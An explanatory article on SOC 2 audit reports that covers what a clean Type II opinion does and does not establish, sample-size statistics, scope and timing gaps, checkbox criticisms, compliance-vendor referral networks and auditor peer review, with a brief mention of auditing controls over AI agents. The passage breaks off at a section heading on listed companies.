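Suppose the payroll processor replaced its IT checklist with an AI agent that reads HR notices and closes accounts. The draft would prompt the auditor and the company to consider who monitors the agent and whether someone could trick it into leaving an account open. At present, they would have to work out these questions from the general criteria on access and software changes.

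These additions are points of focus, however, so a company would not have to address each one. They cover a service organization's controls over the AI it uses or provides, in relation to its commitments to customers. A clean opinion under the new criteria would not be an opinion on an AI model's capabilities.

O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, reports that the AICPA followed in November with a draft update of the description criteria. For AI, the description may matter as much as the controls, since customers who don't know that a model handles part of the service can't ask about it. KPMG says a company's use of AI can affect a SOC report in several areas, including management's description of the system, the company's risk assessment and the competence of the audit team. KPMG gains if companies expect a lot of work, but its point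 about competence also applies to KPMG itself, since an auditor who signs an opinion on controls over data poisoning needs someone on the team who understands it.

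## What does a clean opinion establish, and what does it leave open?

A customer can infer something from each of the three conclusions in a clean Type II opinion, though the inference is usually limited.

| The auditor concludes that | A reader can infer that | It does not follow that |
|---|---|---|
| The description is fair | The company ran the system it describes, with the controls it lists | Systems outside the description are sound |
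| The design is suitable | The controls, if they work, make it reasonably likely that the company keeps its commitments | The commitments are ambitious |
| The controls operated effectively | The controls worked well enough during the period | They never failed, they still work today, or nobody broke in |

Auditors state some of these limits in the report. In the METR report, under "Inherent Limitations", the auditor warns that people make mistakes and get around controls, and that conditions may change or compliance may slip after the date of the opinion. The auditor also notes that the description meets the common needs of many readers and may leave out something a particular reader considers important. This is a Type I report, but the warnings apply equally to Type II reports.

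### Systems outside the scope

Management decides whether the auditor examines the whole company, one subsidiary or unit, one business function, or particular systems, according to *Are Financial Statement Audits Too Coarse?* (Schoenfeld, 2020), a study of SOC reports by an accounting researcher at Dartmouth College. In a financial statement audit, by contrast, the auditor typically has to evaluate everything material to the accounts.

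A clean opinion covers only the system described in the report. OneTrust, for example, has a separate report on its Certification Automation system for the year to April 30, 2026, and the auditor's opinion in it does not extend to OneTrust's other products, though they may share some of the same controls. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a much wider scope. *Spring 2026 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* (2026) puts it at 188 services, but a customer still has to check that the ones it uses are included. HITRUST, which runs a competing assurance scheme, lists reasons why a professionally prepared report may be insufficient, and the first is that the scope does not match the service in use. HITRUST has an interest in pointing this out, but any buyer can check by comparing the system named in the report with the product named in the contract.

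Attackers can target systems outside the boundary. Suppose the payroll processor's report covers its payroll application, but its support staff paste salary details into a separate help-desk tool that the description leaves out. The auditor should object if the description implies that salary data never leaves the application. Otherwise, the auditor can issue a clean opinion on the application even though nobody has tested the help-desk tool, which holds the same data.

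### What a sample can show

In the worked example, the auditor tested 25 departures and found one late account closure. Suppose instead that IT had closed all 25 accounts on time. How often could the control still be failing?

Call the true failure rate *p*. If the auditor picks items at random from a large population, the chance that any one item is fine is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* items are fine is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that a clean sample does not rule out at 95% confidence, set that chance equal to 5% and solve for *p*:

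(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This gives 11.3% for 25 items and 4.9% for 60. The last column of the table below shows how often the test would find no exceptions in a control that actually fails 4% of the time.

| Items tested, no exceptions | Highest failure rate not ruled out at 95% confidence | Chance that a control with a 4% failure rate shows no exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 82% |
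| 10 | 25.9% | 66% |
| 25 | 11.3% | 36% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 20% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 2% |

The 95% figure means that if the true rate were 11.3% or higher, an auditor drawing 25 random items would get a clean sample at most one time in 20. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 11.3%. To lower the limit to 1%, the auditor would have to test 299 items without finding an exception. One exception in the sample of 25 would raise the limit from 11.3% to about 17.6%.

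For a company that makes 8,000 access changes a year, an 11.3% failure rate would mean about 900 failures. Most controls that pass presumably fail much less often, but a sample of 25 is too small to confirm that. It can also easily miss short breakdowns. If a control stopped working completely for one week of the year and the events were spread evenly, a random sample of 25 would miss that week about 62% of the time.

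The formula depends on some assumptions:

- **The population is complete.** Items missing from the list have no chance of selection, so the result does not apply to them.
- **The choice is random.** Linford & Co names four methods of selection: simple random, systematic, haphazard and block. In systematic selection the auditor might take every tenth item. In haphazard selection the auditor picks without a fixed method, and a block is a run of neighbouring items. The formula is for simple random selection. Twenty-five consecutive departures in March would say a lot about March and little about September.
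- **The population is large.** With only 80 leavers, a clean sample of 25 does better than the formula suggests. It rules out eight or more late closures at 95% confidence, so the most that could remain is seven, or 8.8%.

The auditor also has to recognize a failure when they see one. If HR recorded the wrong leaving date for an employee, for instance, an account that was closed late could appear to have been closed on time.

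Auditors often set sample sizes by judgment and need not aim for a particular confidence level, such as 95%. Linford & Co says the size depends on the population, the risk and the number of deviations the auditor can accept. An auditor might reasonably test fewer departed employees if a second control would quickly catch an account left open. Using the same sample sizes for every client is harder to defend. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* mentions this among the signs that an engagement does not respond to the client's own risks.

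The 11.3% figure is not the chance that the opinion is mistaken, because the auditor bases the opinion on many tests, and several controls may protect against the same failure. The formula also does not suit every control. A quarterly review happens only four times a year, so the auditor cannot sample 25 reviews. For a setting that software enforces automatically, the auditor may inspect the configuration once. That inspection is strong evidence about the setting at that moment, but to rely on it for the whole year, the auditor needs to know who could change the setting and whether anyone did.

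### Evidence from the company's own records

The auditor in the worked example gets the list of leavers from the payroll processor, which is normal because nobody else has one. In *SOC 2 Challenges*, an article from the accounting firm Keiter, Moschella describes producing complete populations as one of the two biggest difficulties most clients have in SOC audits.

A list can be incomplete without any dishonesty. HR may record employees but not contractors, so the auditor could test every name on the list and learn nothing about contractors' accounts. The auditor can look for gaps by comparing the list with payroll records, watching an employee run the query that produces it, or checking that the owners of accounts IT disabled appear on it. These checks are good at catching careless omissions, but because the company also supplies the records used for comparison, they are much less likely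 to reveal that it has altered both sets.

For these reasons the type of test matters as well as the number of items. In *Are Financial Statement Audits Too Coarse?*, Schoenfeld describes several tests from real SOC reports:

- To check two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password, an auditor interviewed system managers and then inspected the configuration for remote logins.
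- To check who could handle encryption keys, an auditor asked the cryptography manager whether the company had documented the roles, then selected a sample of the employees and compared their access with company policy.
- To check access to physical servers, an auditor watched an engineer without the right permissions try to log in.

In the first two cases, the auditor interviewed someone, then looked for evidence that did not depend on the answer. The result would have been much weaker if the auditor had stopped after the interview. A manager may describe the policy when the practice is different, may not know that another office works differently, and usually has a reason to want a good report.

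KPMG's *Beyond compliance* (2025) ranks the methods in the same way. It says inspecting evidence or re-performing a sample of transactions is generally more persuasive than observation or inquiry, and that heavy reliance on inquiry may indicate insufficient verification. It also warns against generic descriptions of tests. KPMG wrote the guide to warn buyers against cheaper competitors, so its praise for established firms deserves some skepticism. Its advice about evidence is easier to accept, since a reader can apply it to a KPMG report as well. A result of "no exceptions" has weak support if the only test listed for the control is "inquired of management".

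### The gap after the period

A Type II opinion covers nothing after the end of its period, and customers nearly always read it later. Automation Consultants' *SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2025) covers April 1 to October 1, 2025, but is dated December 10, 70 days later. According to an AICPA notice in the report, the company may use the SOC logo for 12 months from the report date, so it could display the logo until December 2026, more than 14 months after the period ended.

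Schellman tells companies planning a report that evidence about controls in earlier periods is not evidence that they work in the current one. The advice concerns what an auditor may rely on, but a customer has the same problem. A company might have replaced its login system or lost half its security team the week after the period ended. It most probably did neither, and last year's clean report is a reason to expect decent controls this year, but that is the reader's forecast, and the auditor has given no opinion on it.

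Companies commonly cover the gap with a bridge letter, in which management typically states whether it knows of any significant changes to its controls since the period ended. *What Should You Consider When Determining SOC Report Testing Period*, by the accounting firm Schneider Downs, says that customers often ask for one when a report covers only part of the time they need. If a report's period ends on September 30 and a customer's financial year ends on December 31, the letter would cover October to December.

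Management alone issues the letter. The auditor does not test the controls for those months, so the letter has about as much weight as management's assertion would have without an audit. It gives the customer a written statement to hold the company to, and management might hesitate to sign one it knows is false. But an honest manager can sign a letter saying that nothing has changed while IT is closing accounts late, because nobody has checked. If the company's reports cover consecutive periods, the next one will include the same months, and the customer can compare it with the letter.

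More frequent reports shorten the gap. AWS's *SOC FAQs* says that the company issues SOC 2 reports twice a year, each covering 12 months, so consecutive reports overlap by about six months. A small software firm, though, would probably find a second audit each year hard to justify.

Shortening the audit period is a poor way to get fresher evidence. Schellman notes that the shorter the period, the less likely the auditor is to obtain enough evidence for an opinion. A quarterly access review, for example, happens only once in three months. Schneider Downs says that an auditor may agree to a short period for a company's first report or after major changes, but that later reports should cover at least six months.

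### When a company with a clean report has a breach

A breach does not prove that the auditor was wrong, and a clean report does not prove that the company was careful. To see what went wrong, a customer has to find the failed control and check whether it was in scope. The payroll processor could have a clean report in any of these invented cases:

- Attackers guess a password for the help-desk tool that the description leaves out. The failed control was out of scope, and the opinion on the payroll application may be entirely correct.
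- Attackers use the account of a former employee, which IT closed late and which was not in the auditor's sample. The control was in scope and failed. The opinion could still be reasonable if this was a rare slip, since the auditor never said that every closure was on time.
- Attackers exploit a flaw in a server 20 days after the supplier releases a fix. The company's control allows 30 days, so it worked exactly as written. Here the customer should question the design, and whether the auditor was right to accept it.
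- Attackers get in through a login system that the company installed two months after the period ended. The control belongs to a system that the report covers, but the auditor never tested the new version.

The second and third cases are the most awkward for the auditor, but even then a customer could not know whether the audit work was poor without seeing the auditor's working papers. Schoenfeld compares SOC audits with financial audits, which do not guarantee that a company's accounts are free of fraud. He says audit firms typically cannot be held liable for a breach at a client unless they were negligent.

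If the breach happened during the period, the report may mention it among the company's system incidents. But a company can only disclose incidents it knows about. If intruders copied data in May and left no obvious trace, that year's report would not mention the breach. The auditor's tests of access reviews and password settings are not designed to find intruders.

### Do SOC reports go with better outcomes?

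There is little published research on whether companies with SOC 2 reports have fewer breaches, better controls or higher sales. The most relevant work is by Schoenfeld, who noted that recent surveys of audit research did not mention SOC audits.

Schoenfeld (2024), in *Cyber risk and voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) audits*, studied the companies in the S&P 500 as of mid-2019. He could tell from their websites whether about 12% of them had SOC reports from 2018 onward, and he asked the investor relations departments of the rest. He found that 146 companies (29%) had some kind of SOC audit, including 62% of those in information technology and 8% of those in materials. After adjusting for size, industry and other company characteristics, he found that companies with SOC audits paid their auditors about $900,000 (roughly 70%) more a year in audit-related fees. This is far above the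 $20,000 to $100,000 that Anderson gives as the usual price of a SOC 2 Type II, probably because these are some of the largest companies in the country and may buy several reports. Alphabet paid $6.2 million for SOC audits in 2018.

The study shows who buys SOC reports and roughly what they pay. It does not measure breaches, and it mostly combines SOC 1 with SOC 2 because many companies would not say which they had. Schoenfeld's blog summary, *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits*, suggests that if managers choose rationally, the benefits are at least equal to the fees. Even if so, the benefit could be a contract the company would otherwise have lost, without any improvement in security.

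Research on financial audits addresses breaches more directly. Liu (2025), in *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches*, studied American public companies, whose auditors must test the IT controls relevant to the accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates these auditors, inspects their work and sometimes finds faults in their IT testing. Liu used these findings, along with breaches at an auditor's other clients, as outside shocks that push the auditor to improve. Clients of auditors who improved their IT testing were significantly less likely to have a data breach. Liu (2023), an earlier version of the paper, plausibly suggests that work on a company's financial systems may also protect its other systems because its data and control systems are increasingly integrated.

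Liu's design is valuable because the client does not choose the shock. If careful companies hired careful auditors, a plain comparison would overstate how much the auditors help. The result is encouraging for SOC 2, since it suggests that testing IT controls well can prevent breaches. But part of the improvement came from PCAOB inspections, and KPMG notes that the PCAOB does not oversee SOC work. The finding also concerns better testing compared with worse testing, so a company that buys a cheap, superficial report should not expect the same effect.

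*The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018), an older study, gives a more mixed picture. It compared publicly reported breaches with the opinions on internal control that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires from many American public companies. The opinions were adverse in all the cases of credit card data breaches and in about a third of the insider breaches. Where the breach involved a portable device, controls were judged effective in 88% of cases. However, these opinions cover controls over financial reporting, and a stolen laptop full of customer records may have no effect on the accounts. The percentages also describe only cases where a breach happened, so they do not show how often companies without breaches received adverse opinions.

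According to the American Accounting Association's *The Impact of Cybersecurity Risk Management Examinations and Cybersecurity Incidents*, investors can initially think better of an audit firm's competence when it also performs a client's SOC for Cybersecurity examination, but the effect reverses if the client later has a cybersecurity incident. This gives audit firms some reason to do these examinations properly, at least where investors know who the auditor is.

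Most claims that a clean report helps sales come from firms that sell SOC services. *Beyond Compliance* (Segal, 2025), an article from the security firm Coalfire, calls a clean Type II report a company's most powerful tool for accelerating sales. RSM Canada's *SOC reports* cites savings on cyber insurance premiums and more customer trust as benefits. It also quotes IBM's estimate that the average American data breach cost $9.44 million in 2022, but that figure doesn't measure what a SOC report prevents. The claim about sales is plausible in the narrow sense that getting a report makes a sale possible when a customer refuses to buy without one.

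That also makes the effect of SOC 2 hard to study. CBIZ's *2024 SOC Benchmarking Report* (2024), an accounting and advisory firm's review of 73 SOC 2 and 120 SOC 1 reports, found that the most common reason for getting a report was a request from a customer or vendor. Companies with reports therefore differ from companies without them even before the audit. They tend to hold more of other businesses' data, which makes them more attractive targets and could make SOC 2 look harmful. They may also have more money and more demanding customers, which could make SOC 2 look protective. Companies that monitor their systems well may also report more breaches because they notice more.

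A better study might compare the same companies before and after a large customer starts to require SOC 2 or, like Liu's, use events that improve some auditors' work but not others'. Researchers would also need access to the reports. When Schoenfeld asked for them, some companies said he would have to open a corporate account, which he declined to do on ethical grounds.

### The case for the reports

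Defenders of SOC 2 can reply that much of this criticism treats the report as a guarantee, when the AICPA designed it to help informed readers assess risk for themselves. The comparison of SOC examinations on the Department of Labor's website, appended to Blanco and Best's written statement on cybersecurity in health benefit plans, describes the purpose as providing information about the system and its controls along with the auditor's opinion. Readers of a financial audit normally see only the opinion. A Type II report also includes the auditor's tests and results, so a customer can decide whether a late account closure matters for the data it plans to share.

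The realistic alternatives are not very good either. Schoenfeld points out that letting every customer audit AWS's systems would cause considerable disruption, so AWS pays for one audit that many customers can use. Customers who want answers without an audit usually send the vendor a security questionnaire to fill in about itself. CBIZ cites a Cyentia Institute study in which 84% of companies used such questionnaires, some with more than 2,500 questions, but only 34% of the professionals who manage vendor risk found them useful. CBIZ is arguing for SOC 2 here, but even a little independent testing is better than none. This defence is weaker for customers who file the report unread, because they get little more from it than from the logo.

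Preparing for the audit may also be useful in itself. Schoenfeld suggests that managers may learn things about their company during a SOC audit, as research has found they do during financial audits. The payroll processor might compile a full list of leavers for the first time and discover that HR's notices never reach the team that manages the databases. If it fixes this before the period begins, its customers are safer, but the report won't show the improvement. How often this happens is unknown. It depends on whether the company examines its own practice while preparing, which a company that copies its controls from a template has less reason to do.

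## Why do critics call SOC 2 a checkbox exercise?

A customer who files a SOC 2 report without reading it is using it as a checkbox, because the customer has checked only that the vendor has one. Customers treated SAS 70, an older kind of report, in much the same way, and the AICPA created SOC 2 partly in response.

### The SAS 70 precedent

The AICPA issued Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70 in 1992 for reports on controls at a service organization that could affect its customers' financial statements. The reports were intended for the customers' auditors, who knew which controls mattered to the accounts and could spot a missing one, so the AICPA could leave the choice of controls to the service organization.

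Demand for SAS 70 reports grew after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, when public companies needed evidence about their vendors' controls. Vendors then began to offer the same reports as proof of security. The security executive Zeltser writes in *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox* that "SAS 70 certified" had become marketing language by the late 2000s.

The research firm Gartner criticized this practice in a July 2010 press release, which InsuranceNewsNet published as *Gartner Says SAS 70 Is Not Proof of Security, Continuity or Privacy* (2010). Its analyst Jay Heiser said a SAS 70 Type II report showed only that a provider was effectively performing "those controls that they paid the auditing firm to evaluate". Gartner accepted that the report gave very high assurance about those controls, but objected that a cloud customer, unlike a financial auditor, might not notice which controls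 were missing.

Chris Schellman, whose firm SAS 70 Solutions sold the audits, replied in Accounting Today's *Gartner Report on SAS 70 Audits Creates Confusion* that misuse and ignorance were at fault, and that the standard worked for its intended purpose. He had a point, because customers who cared about security could have asked for a better-suited report based on the AICPA's SysTrust criteria for reliable systems, which date from 1999 (Boritz, Bagranoff and colleagues, 2025, *Panel on SOC 2 and SOC 2+ Assurance Services*). The lack of a suitable standard therefore can't fully explain why so many relied on SAS 70.

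SOC 2 followed in 2011 and fixed part of the problem.

| | SAS 70 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Controls that could affect customers' accounts | Controls over security and related matters |
| Benchmark for the controls | Chosen by the company | The Trust Services Criteria |
| Written assertion by management | Not required | Required |
| Who sets the scope | The company | The company |
| Who picks and pays the auditor | The company | The company |

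Companies continued to present these reports as security certifications after the old standard was replaced. In August 2011, Feigenbaum (2011), in *Security First*, announced that Google had been "certified" under SSAE 16 and ISAE 3402, and presented this as assurance that customers' data was safe. Both are standards for reports on controls relevant to financial reporting. Gartner's main complaint, that the report was not about security, does not apply to SOC 2, but the complaints about who sets the scope, who pays and who reads the result still do.

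### The company chooses the scope and the controls

Zeltser argues that vendors have an incentive to leave their weakest processes out of the report's scope and to pick a reporting period that avoids known problems. He names no examples, and a customer would struggle to find any, since reports include little information about what they leave out.

The categories that companies choose give some indirect evidence for this criticism. All 73 SOC 2 reports that CBIZ studied covered security, and 64% covered confidentiality, but only 7% covered privacy. Privacy adds 18 criteria, compared with two for confidentiality, and CBIZ considers this a significant deterrent. Some of the companies may handle little personal data, so the low figure doesn't prove that they were avoiding scrutiny.

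Even an audit with a broad scope can leave out what a customer expects it to cover. Willison (2022) quotes the security engineer Thomas Ptacek, who says SOC 2 is about the security of the company, not of its products. In his example, an audit might show whether support staff can get into production machines, but not whether an attacker could do so by typing database commands into a web form. An auditor may check that the company tests its software for such flaws, but does not normally look for the flaws directly.

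Defenders of SOC 2 usually argue that different companies need different controls. Chris Schellman called flexibility the strength of SAS 70, and the same argument applies to SOC 2. A data center needs guards and fire suppression, while a ten-person software firm that rents all its servers does not. A fixed list would push companies to adopt controls that don't help them, which would also be a checkbox exercise. The SOC 2 reports in CBIZ's sample had between 34 and 382 controls, and the longest list is not necessarily the best. CBIZ thinks 50 to 60 controls cover security sufficiently for most of its clients.

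This defense is sound for the controls, because the service auditor has to judge whether they meet the criteria. It is weaker for the scope, because only the customer can say that the help-desk tool should have been included.

### The company pays the auditor

A company that finds its auditor too strict can hire another one the next year. Bryan Frimin, a co-founder of the compliance software company Probo, argues in *An Open Letter to AICPA and ISO Accreditation Bodies* that this is why many auditors choose to be lenient. The letter puts most of the blame on auditors rather than on software vendors like Probo.

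Companies also pay for their own financial audits, and Schoenfeld notes that the same independence requirements apply to SOC audits. This only partly answers the criticism, because the PCAOB also inspects listed companies' financial auditors.

Figures from two firms that sell audits suggest that auditors don't simply give clients the results they want. In CBIZ's study of 193 SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports, 54.9% had at least one exception and 10.9% had a qualified opinion. Lazarus Alliance's *2026 SOC 2 Audit Benchmark Report* (2026) found exceptions in 53 of the firm's own 75 examinations.

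Reporting exceptions is a fairly easy way for an auditor to show rigor, however, because the client can still advertise a clean opinion. CBIZ noticed two or three reports with unqualified opinions despite many exceptions on related criteria or objectives. Auditors must explain why they qualify an opinion but not why they leave one unqualified, so a reader can't tell whether such an auditor had good reasons or gave in to the client.

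### Buyers ask whether a report exists

Zeltser says that SOC 2 now appears in purchasing questionnaires as a yes-or-no item, and that many companies aim to pass that check rather than show that they have a strong security program. In a discussion on the forum Hacker News about whether SOC 2 is "legit", Thomas Ptacek (tptacek) called it a "sales-enablement tool". He advised companies to keep it separate from their security work and to put it off until answering customers' calls and questionnaires costs more than the report.

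Evidence on how buyers read SOC 2 reports is limited. NCC Group's *When assessing a third party is a SOC 2 report enough* claims that organizations rarely take the time to read and understand one fully, but NCC Group sells security assessments, and it recommends using the SOC 2 report to supplement a comprehensive security questionnaire. For ProcessUnity's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026*, the Ponemon Institute surveyed 1,465 people who assess vendors. Of these, 63% said one assessment takes their team more than 40 hours, 40% had a backlog, and only 49% measured whether their assessments work. The survey was not specifically about SOC 2, and ProcessUnity sells software for these assessments, but the results suggest why an overworked team might settle for checking that a report exists.

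Defenders reply that the AICPA restricts SOC 2 reports to informed readers, and that an auditor is not to blame if a customer ignores 100 pages of evidence. Zeltser noted in *Cloud security beyond SAS 70* that a provider could share a SAS 70 report only with existing customers, so prospective customers could judge the provider by little more than the report's existence. SOC 2 improved on this by letting prospective customers read the report before they sign.

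But careful reading takes time. The average SOC 2 report in CBIZ's study had 124 controls, and the average system description across SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports was 24 pages long, according to Marcum's *The Evolution Of SOC Reporting* (2025). At two hours per report, a company with 200 vendors would spend 400 hours a year on them. It would be reasonable to read closely only the reports of vendors that hold sensitive data or run something critical, such as the payroll processor, and to treat the rest as a checkbox.

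### Strong and weak reports look the same in procurement

If buyers check only that a report exists, a company gets no extra sales by paying for a careful audit, and an auditor has trouble charging for the extra work. The SOC 2 Quality Guild, a group of practitioners who assess vendors, says that teams have no shared way to judge reports, so they may treat all reports as equally credible or rely on anecdotes and brand names.

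Some buyers seem to reject reports from auditors with a bad reputation. Fractional CISO's *The Fall of SOC 2* mentions stories of major companies doing this, but the stories are secondhand, and Fractional CISO sells security advice. If more buyers did this, companies would have a reason to pay for better audits.

Nobody has published a good estimate of how many reports are weak. The compliance company Thoropass says in *Has SOC 2 been commoditized* that "rubber-stamp" audits are everywhere. Amy Pawlicki, a vice president at the AICPA, says most service organizations hire credible firms. Both organizations benefit from their claims, and neither gives figures. Boritz and colleagues found little academic research on SOC 2 and listed "fake reports" among the subjects that still need studying.

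### Software vendors and their referral networks

Compliance software connects to a company's systems to collect evidence and track controls. Zeltser credits products such as Vanta and Drata with making SOC 2 affordable for startups. In the February 2026 Journal of Accountancy article *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, accountants who perform SOC examinations warned about how some vendors sell these tools.

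Critics described a market with dozens of vendors, some of which promise "compliance" within weeks or even hours. Most vendors are not accounting firms and cannot sign an opinion, so some send their customers to networks of accounting firms, often small ones. Marketing for these referrals sometimes mentions thousands of reports a year. Terry O'Brien of Schellman said that any five reports from such a source are "exactly the same, with a different client logo on it". Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group, spoke of "intense fee pressures" on mid-sized firms. The journal also warned that auditors may rush to meet deadlines and rely too heavily on inquiry, which means taking the client's word.

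A promise of a report within weeks could cover, at most, the preparation or a quick Type I report. A complete Type II engagement takes longer because the review period alone usually lasts months, and Marcum puts the average wait between the end of that period and the report at 69.9 days.

The AICPA had raised similar concerns in December 2022, as Grant Thornton's *What businesses need to know about SOC 2 developments* recounts. By April 2026, the concern had extended to contracts between vendors and auditors. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists terms that may threaten an auditor's independence or ability to follow the standards:

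- The vendor supplies a large share of the auditor's clients.
- The vendor sells the examination as part of a package and sets the auditor's fee.
- The auditor must finish by a fixed date, whatever the work turns up.
- The vendor may sit in on discussions between the auditor and the client.
- The auditor may not disparage the vendor, even if the client needs to know about a fault in the tool.
- The auditor must pay the vendor for access to evidence.

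Companies pay their own auditors, and referrals make that conflict of interest worse. An auditor who upsets a compliance software vendor could lose every client the vendor refers, rather than a single fee. Openlane, which itself sells compliance software, says some preferred auditors charge 30% of what similar audits used to cost. At that price, an auditor needs many clients and so depends even more on referrals.

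The most serious charge is that some auditors do no work. In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Pawlicki described vendors that allegedly promise clean opinions and draft boilerplate reports for an uninvolved accountant to sign. She spoke soon after the vendor Delve was anonymously accused of similar practices.

Pawlicki and the other accountants agree that the tools themselves can be useful. An auditor can pull data directly from a client's systems instead of collecting dozens of screenshots. At the payroll processor, a tool might record when IT closed each of the 80 leavers' accounts, so the auditor could test all of them instead of 25. The auditor would still have to find out what the tool doesn't cover. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) describes a tool that confirms that every database it monitors is encrypted, but someone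 still has to check that it monitors every relevant database.

Tools can also make reports longer without making them better. CBIZ found that the share of SOC 2 reports with more than 150 security controls rose from 16% to 23% in a year. It suspects that software vendors' generic checklists are part of the reason.

Most of the accountants who spoke to the journal in February work for firms that compete with the cheap auditors, and Linton said he expects vendors to move into financial audits next. Some critics have less to gain. For example, Kelly (2026), who edits an independent compliance blog, writes in *Boardroom* that boards should question cheap "audit mills". But a low price proves little by itself, and identical reports for different companies are a much stronger sign of a bad audit. A small company with one product and well-organized evidence takes less work to audit, and cheaper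 reports let it compete for customers who would otherwise buy only from large suppliers.

### What would remain if every auditor followed the standards

Some of these criticisms concern auditors who break the rules, and others concern what the rules allow. According to the Journal of Accountancy, auditors do not comply with professional standards when their reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical across engagements because they did not respond to each client's risks. Better enforcement could therefore deal with the worst template reports, but it would do much less about practices the rules allow.

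| Charge | If every auditor followed the standards |
|---|---|
| The company chooses the scope and controls | It would remain. The auditor can reject a misleading description or an unsuitable design, but cannot make the company include another product. |
| The company pays the auditor | It would remain as a temptation, though by assumption no auditor would give in to it. |
| Buyers don't read the report | It would remain, but would do less harm because every report would reflect real testing. |
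| Strong and weak reports look the same | It would partly remain. Companies with strict and lax commitments could still get the same opinion. |
| Vendors push auditors toward templates and haste | It would mostly disappear, because auditors would refuse the deadlines and contract terms that cause it. |

The case against SOC 2 itself is therefore narrower than the label "checkbox exercise" suggests. Companies control the scope of their reports, and some customers don't check whether that scope suits them. The AICPA could require companies to list the products and systems they leave out, which would make the gaps easier to see for customers who read the list.

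### How to spot a template

The quickest test is whether the report could describe another company if someone changed the name. The invented extracts below show the difference for the payroll processor.

| Part of the report | Template | Tailored report |
|---|---|---|
| System description | "The company uses secure cloud infrastructure" | Names the payroll application and its databases, and explains how salary data reaches them |
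| Control | "Access is removed in a timely manner" | "IT closes a leaver's accounts within one working day" |
| Test | "Inquired of management and inspected the policy" | Compared the last working day with the time of closure for 25 of 80 leavers |
| Customer's responsibilities | None, or "use strong passwords" | The customer must remove its own former employees from the payroll application |

The auditor's tests deserve the most attention because they may cover too little to support the conclusion. KPMG warns about a "test of one", where the auditor looks at a single item and concludes that a control worked all year. For example, one security alert proves that the company has an alert system, but not that anyone dealt with the alerts.

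Other signs are harder to interpret. CBIZ sometimes struggled to count the controls in a report because they had no unique identifiers. It also saw a few auditors match controls to every point of focus, which the AICPA does not require. Marcum advises readers to ask questions if a report lists no customer responsibilities or came out more than 90 days after the period ended, though a late report may only mean the company was slow to hand over evidence. If there are exceptions, Deloitte's *Reviewing third party SOC reports* (2025) suggests asking whether the auditor tested the fix.

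A large buyer can also compare several reports from the same auditor. Some standard wording is normal, especially in the opinion, but the risks, controls and sample sizes should differ between a payroll processor and a data center.

These checks work on carelessly written reports, but an auditor who invents tests can invent specific ones, and the reader sees only what the auditor wrote down. A buyer with doubts can ask the vendor's staff which records the auditor requested and whom they dealt with at the audit firm.

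## Who checks the auditors, and what did the Delve affair show?

A customer who doubts a SOC 2 report has no right to see the auditor's working papers. In the United States, state licensing boards, the AICPA's ethics investigators and peer reviewers from other accounting firms can ask for them. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused the compliance startup Delve of mass-producing SOC 2 reports. The evidence came from a leaked spreadsheet rather than from any of these overseers.

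### Licenses and independence

Only a licensed accounting firm may sign a SOC 2 opinion. Each state's board of accountancy licenses firms and can fine them or suspend or revoke their licenses. Boards rely heavily on complaints, and a bad SOC 2 report is unlikely to produce many. The company that paid for it has the clean opinion it wanted, and its customers rarely learn that anything is wrong. A buyer can look up an auditor in CPAverify, a free database run by the boards' national association, but this confirms only that the firm has a license.

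The AICPA's Code of Professional Conduct requires auditors to be independent of their clients in fact and in appearance, meaning they must be unbiased and avoid arrangements that would make an informed outsider doubt it. An auditor cannot own shares in the client or make management's decisions. Helping a client draft its system description is usually acceptable if management takes responsibility for the text and has someone competent to judge it. Adopting a vendor's ready-made conclusions is not acceptable, because only the auditor can decide whether the evidence supports an opinion.

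The independence rules mainly concern the auditor's relationship with the client, and a compliance software vendor is usually not the client. An auditor could have no ties to the companies it examines and still depend on one vendor for most of its income. Other parts of the code cover this case by requiring accountants to be objective and not to subordinate their judgment to others, but a breach of those requirements is harder to prove than a shareholding in a client.

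The AICPA can suspend or expel a member who breaks the code, but it cannot take away a license. It also has mixed interests, because it owns the SOC 2 scheme and wants people to trust the scheme, while many of its members earn more in fees when they issue more reports.

### How peer review works

Peer review is the only one of these checks that happens on a schedule. A firm that performs SOC 2 examinations is normally reviewed every three years, and a new firm's first review is usually due about 18 months after it enrolls. Most states require peer review for a license to do this kind of work.

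The reviewer studies the firm's quality procedures and a sample of its engagements from one year. If the firm does SOC work, the sample must include at least one SOC 1 or SOC 2 examination. The firm chooses and pays its reviewer, so the reviewer has the same conflict of interest as an auditor paid by the company it audits. However, the body that administers the program, often a state society of accountants, must approve the choice of reviewer, and a committee examines the reviewer's work before accepting it.

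The grades resemble audit opinions. "Pass" means the firm's quality system gives reasonable assurance that its work meets professional standards. "Pass with deficiencies" means the system gives that assurance except in certain respects, and "fail" means it does not. An engagement that falls materially short of the standards is "nonconforming". One such engagement does not automatically change the grade, because the reviewer has to decide whether it was an isolated mistake or a sign of a weak system.

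The peer review program is mainly meant to correct bad work. A firm with a poor result may have to train its staff, change its procedures or pay an outsider to check its engagements. If it refuses or repeatedly fails to improve, it can lose its place in the program, which in most states puts its license at risk. The AICPA publishes only some firms' results, but a buyer can ask any auditor for its latest peer review report.

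Passing peer review is fairly weak evidence of the quality of a firm's SOC 2 work, because a firm with hundreds of SOC 2 clients could pass after the reviewer had read one SOC 2 file. The Journal of Accountancy's article on the AICPA's new guidance for peer reviewers does not report how many SOC 2 engagements reviewers have found nonconforming, so an outsider can't tell from it whether such engagements are rare.

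### The stricter regime for listed companies

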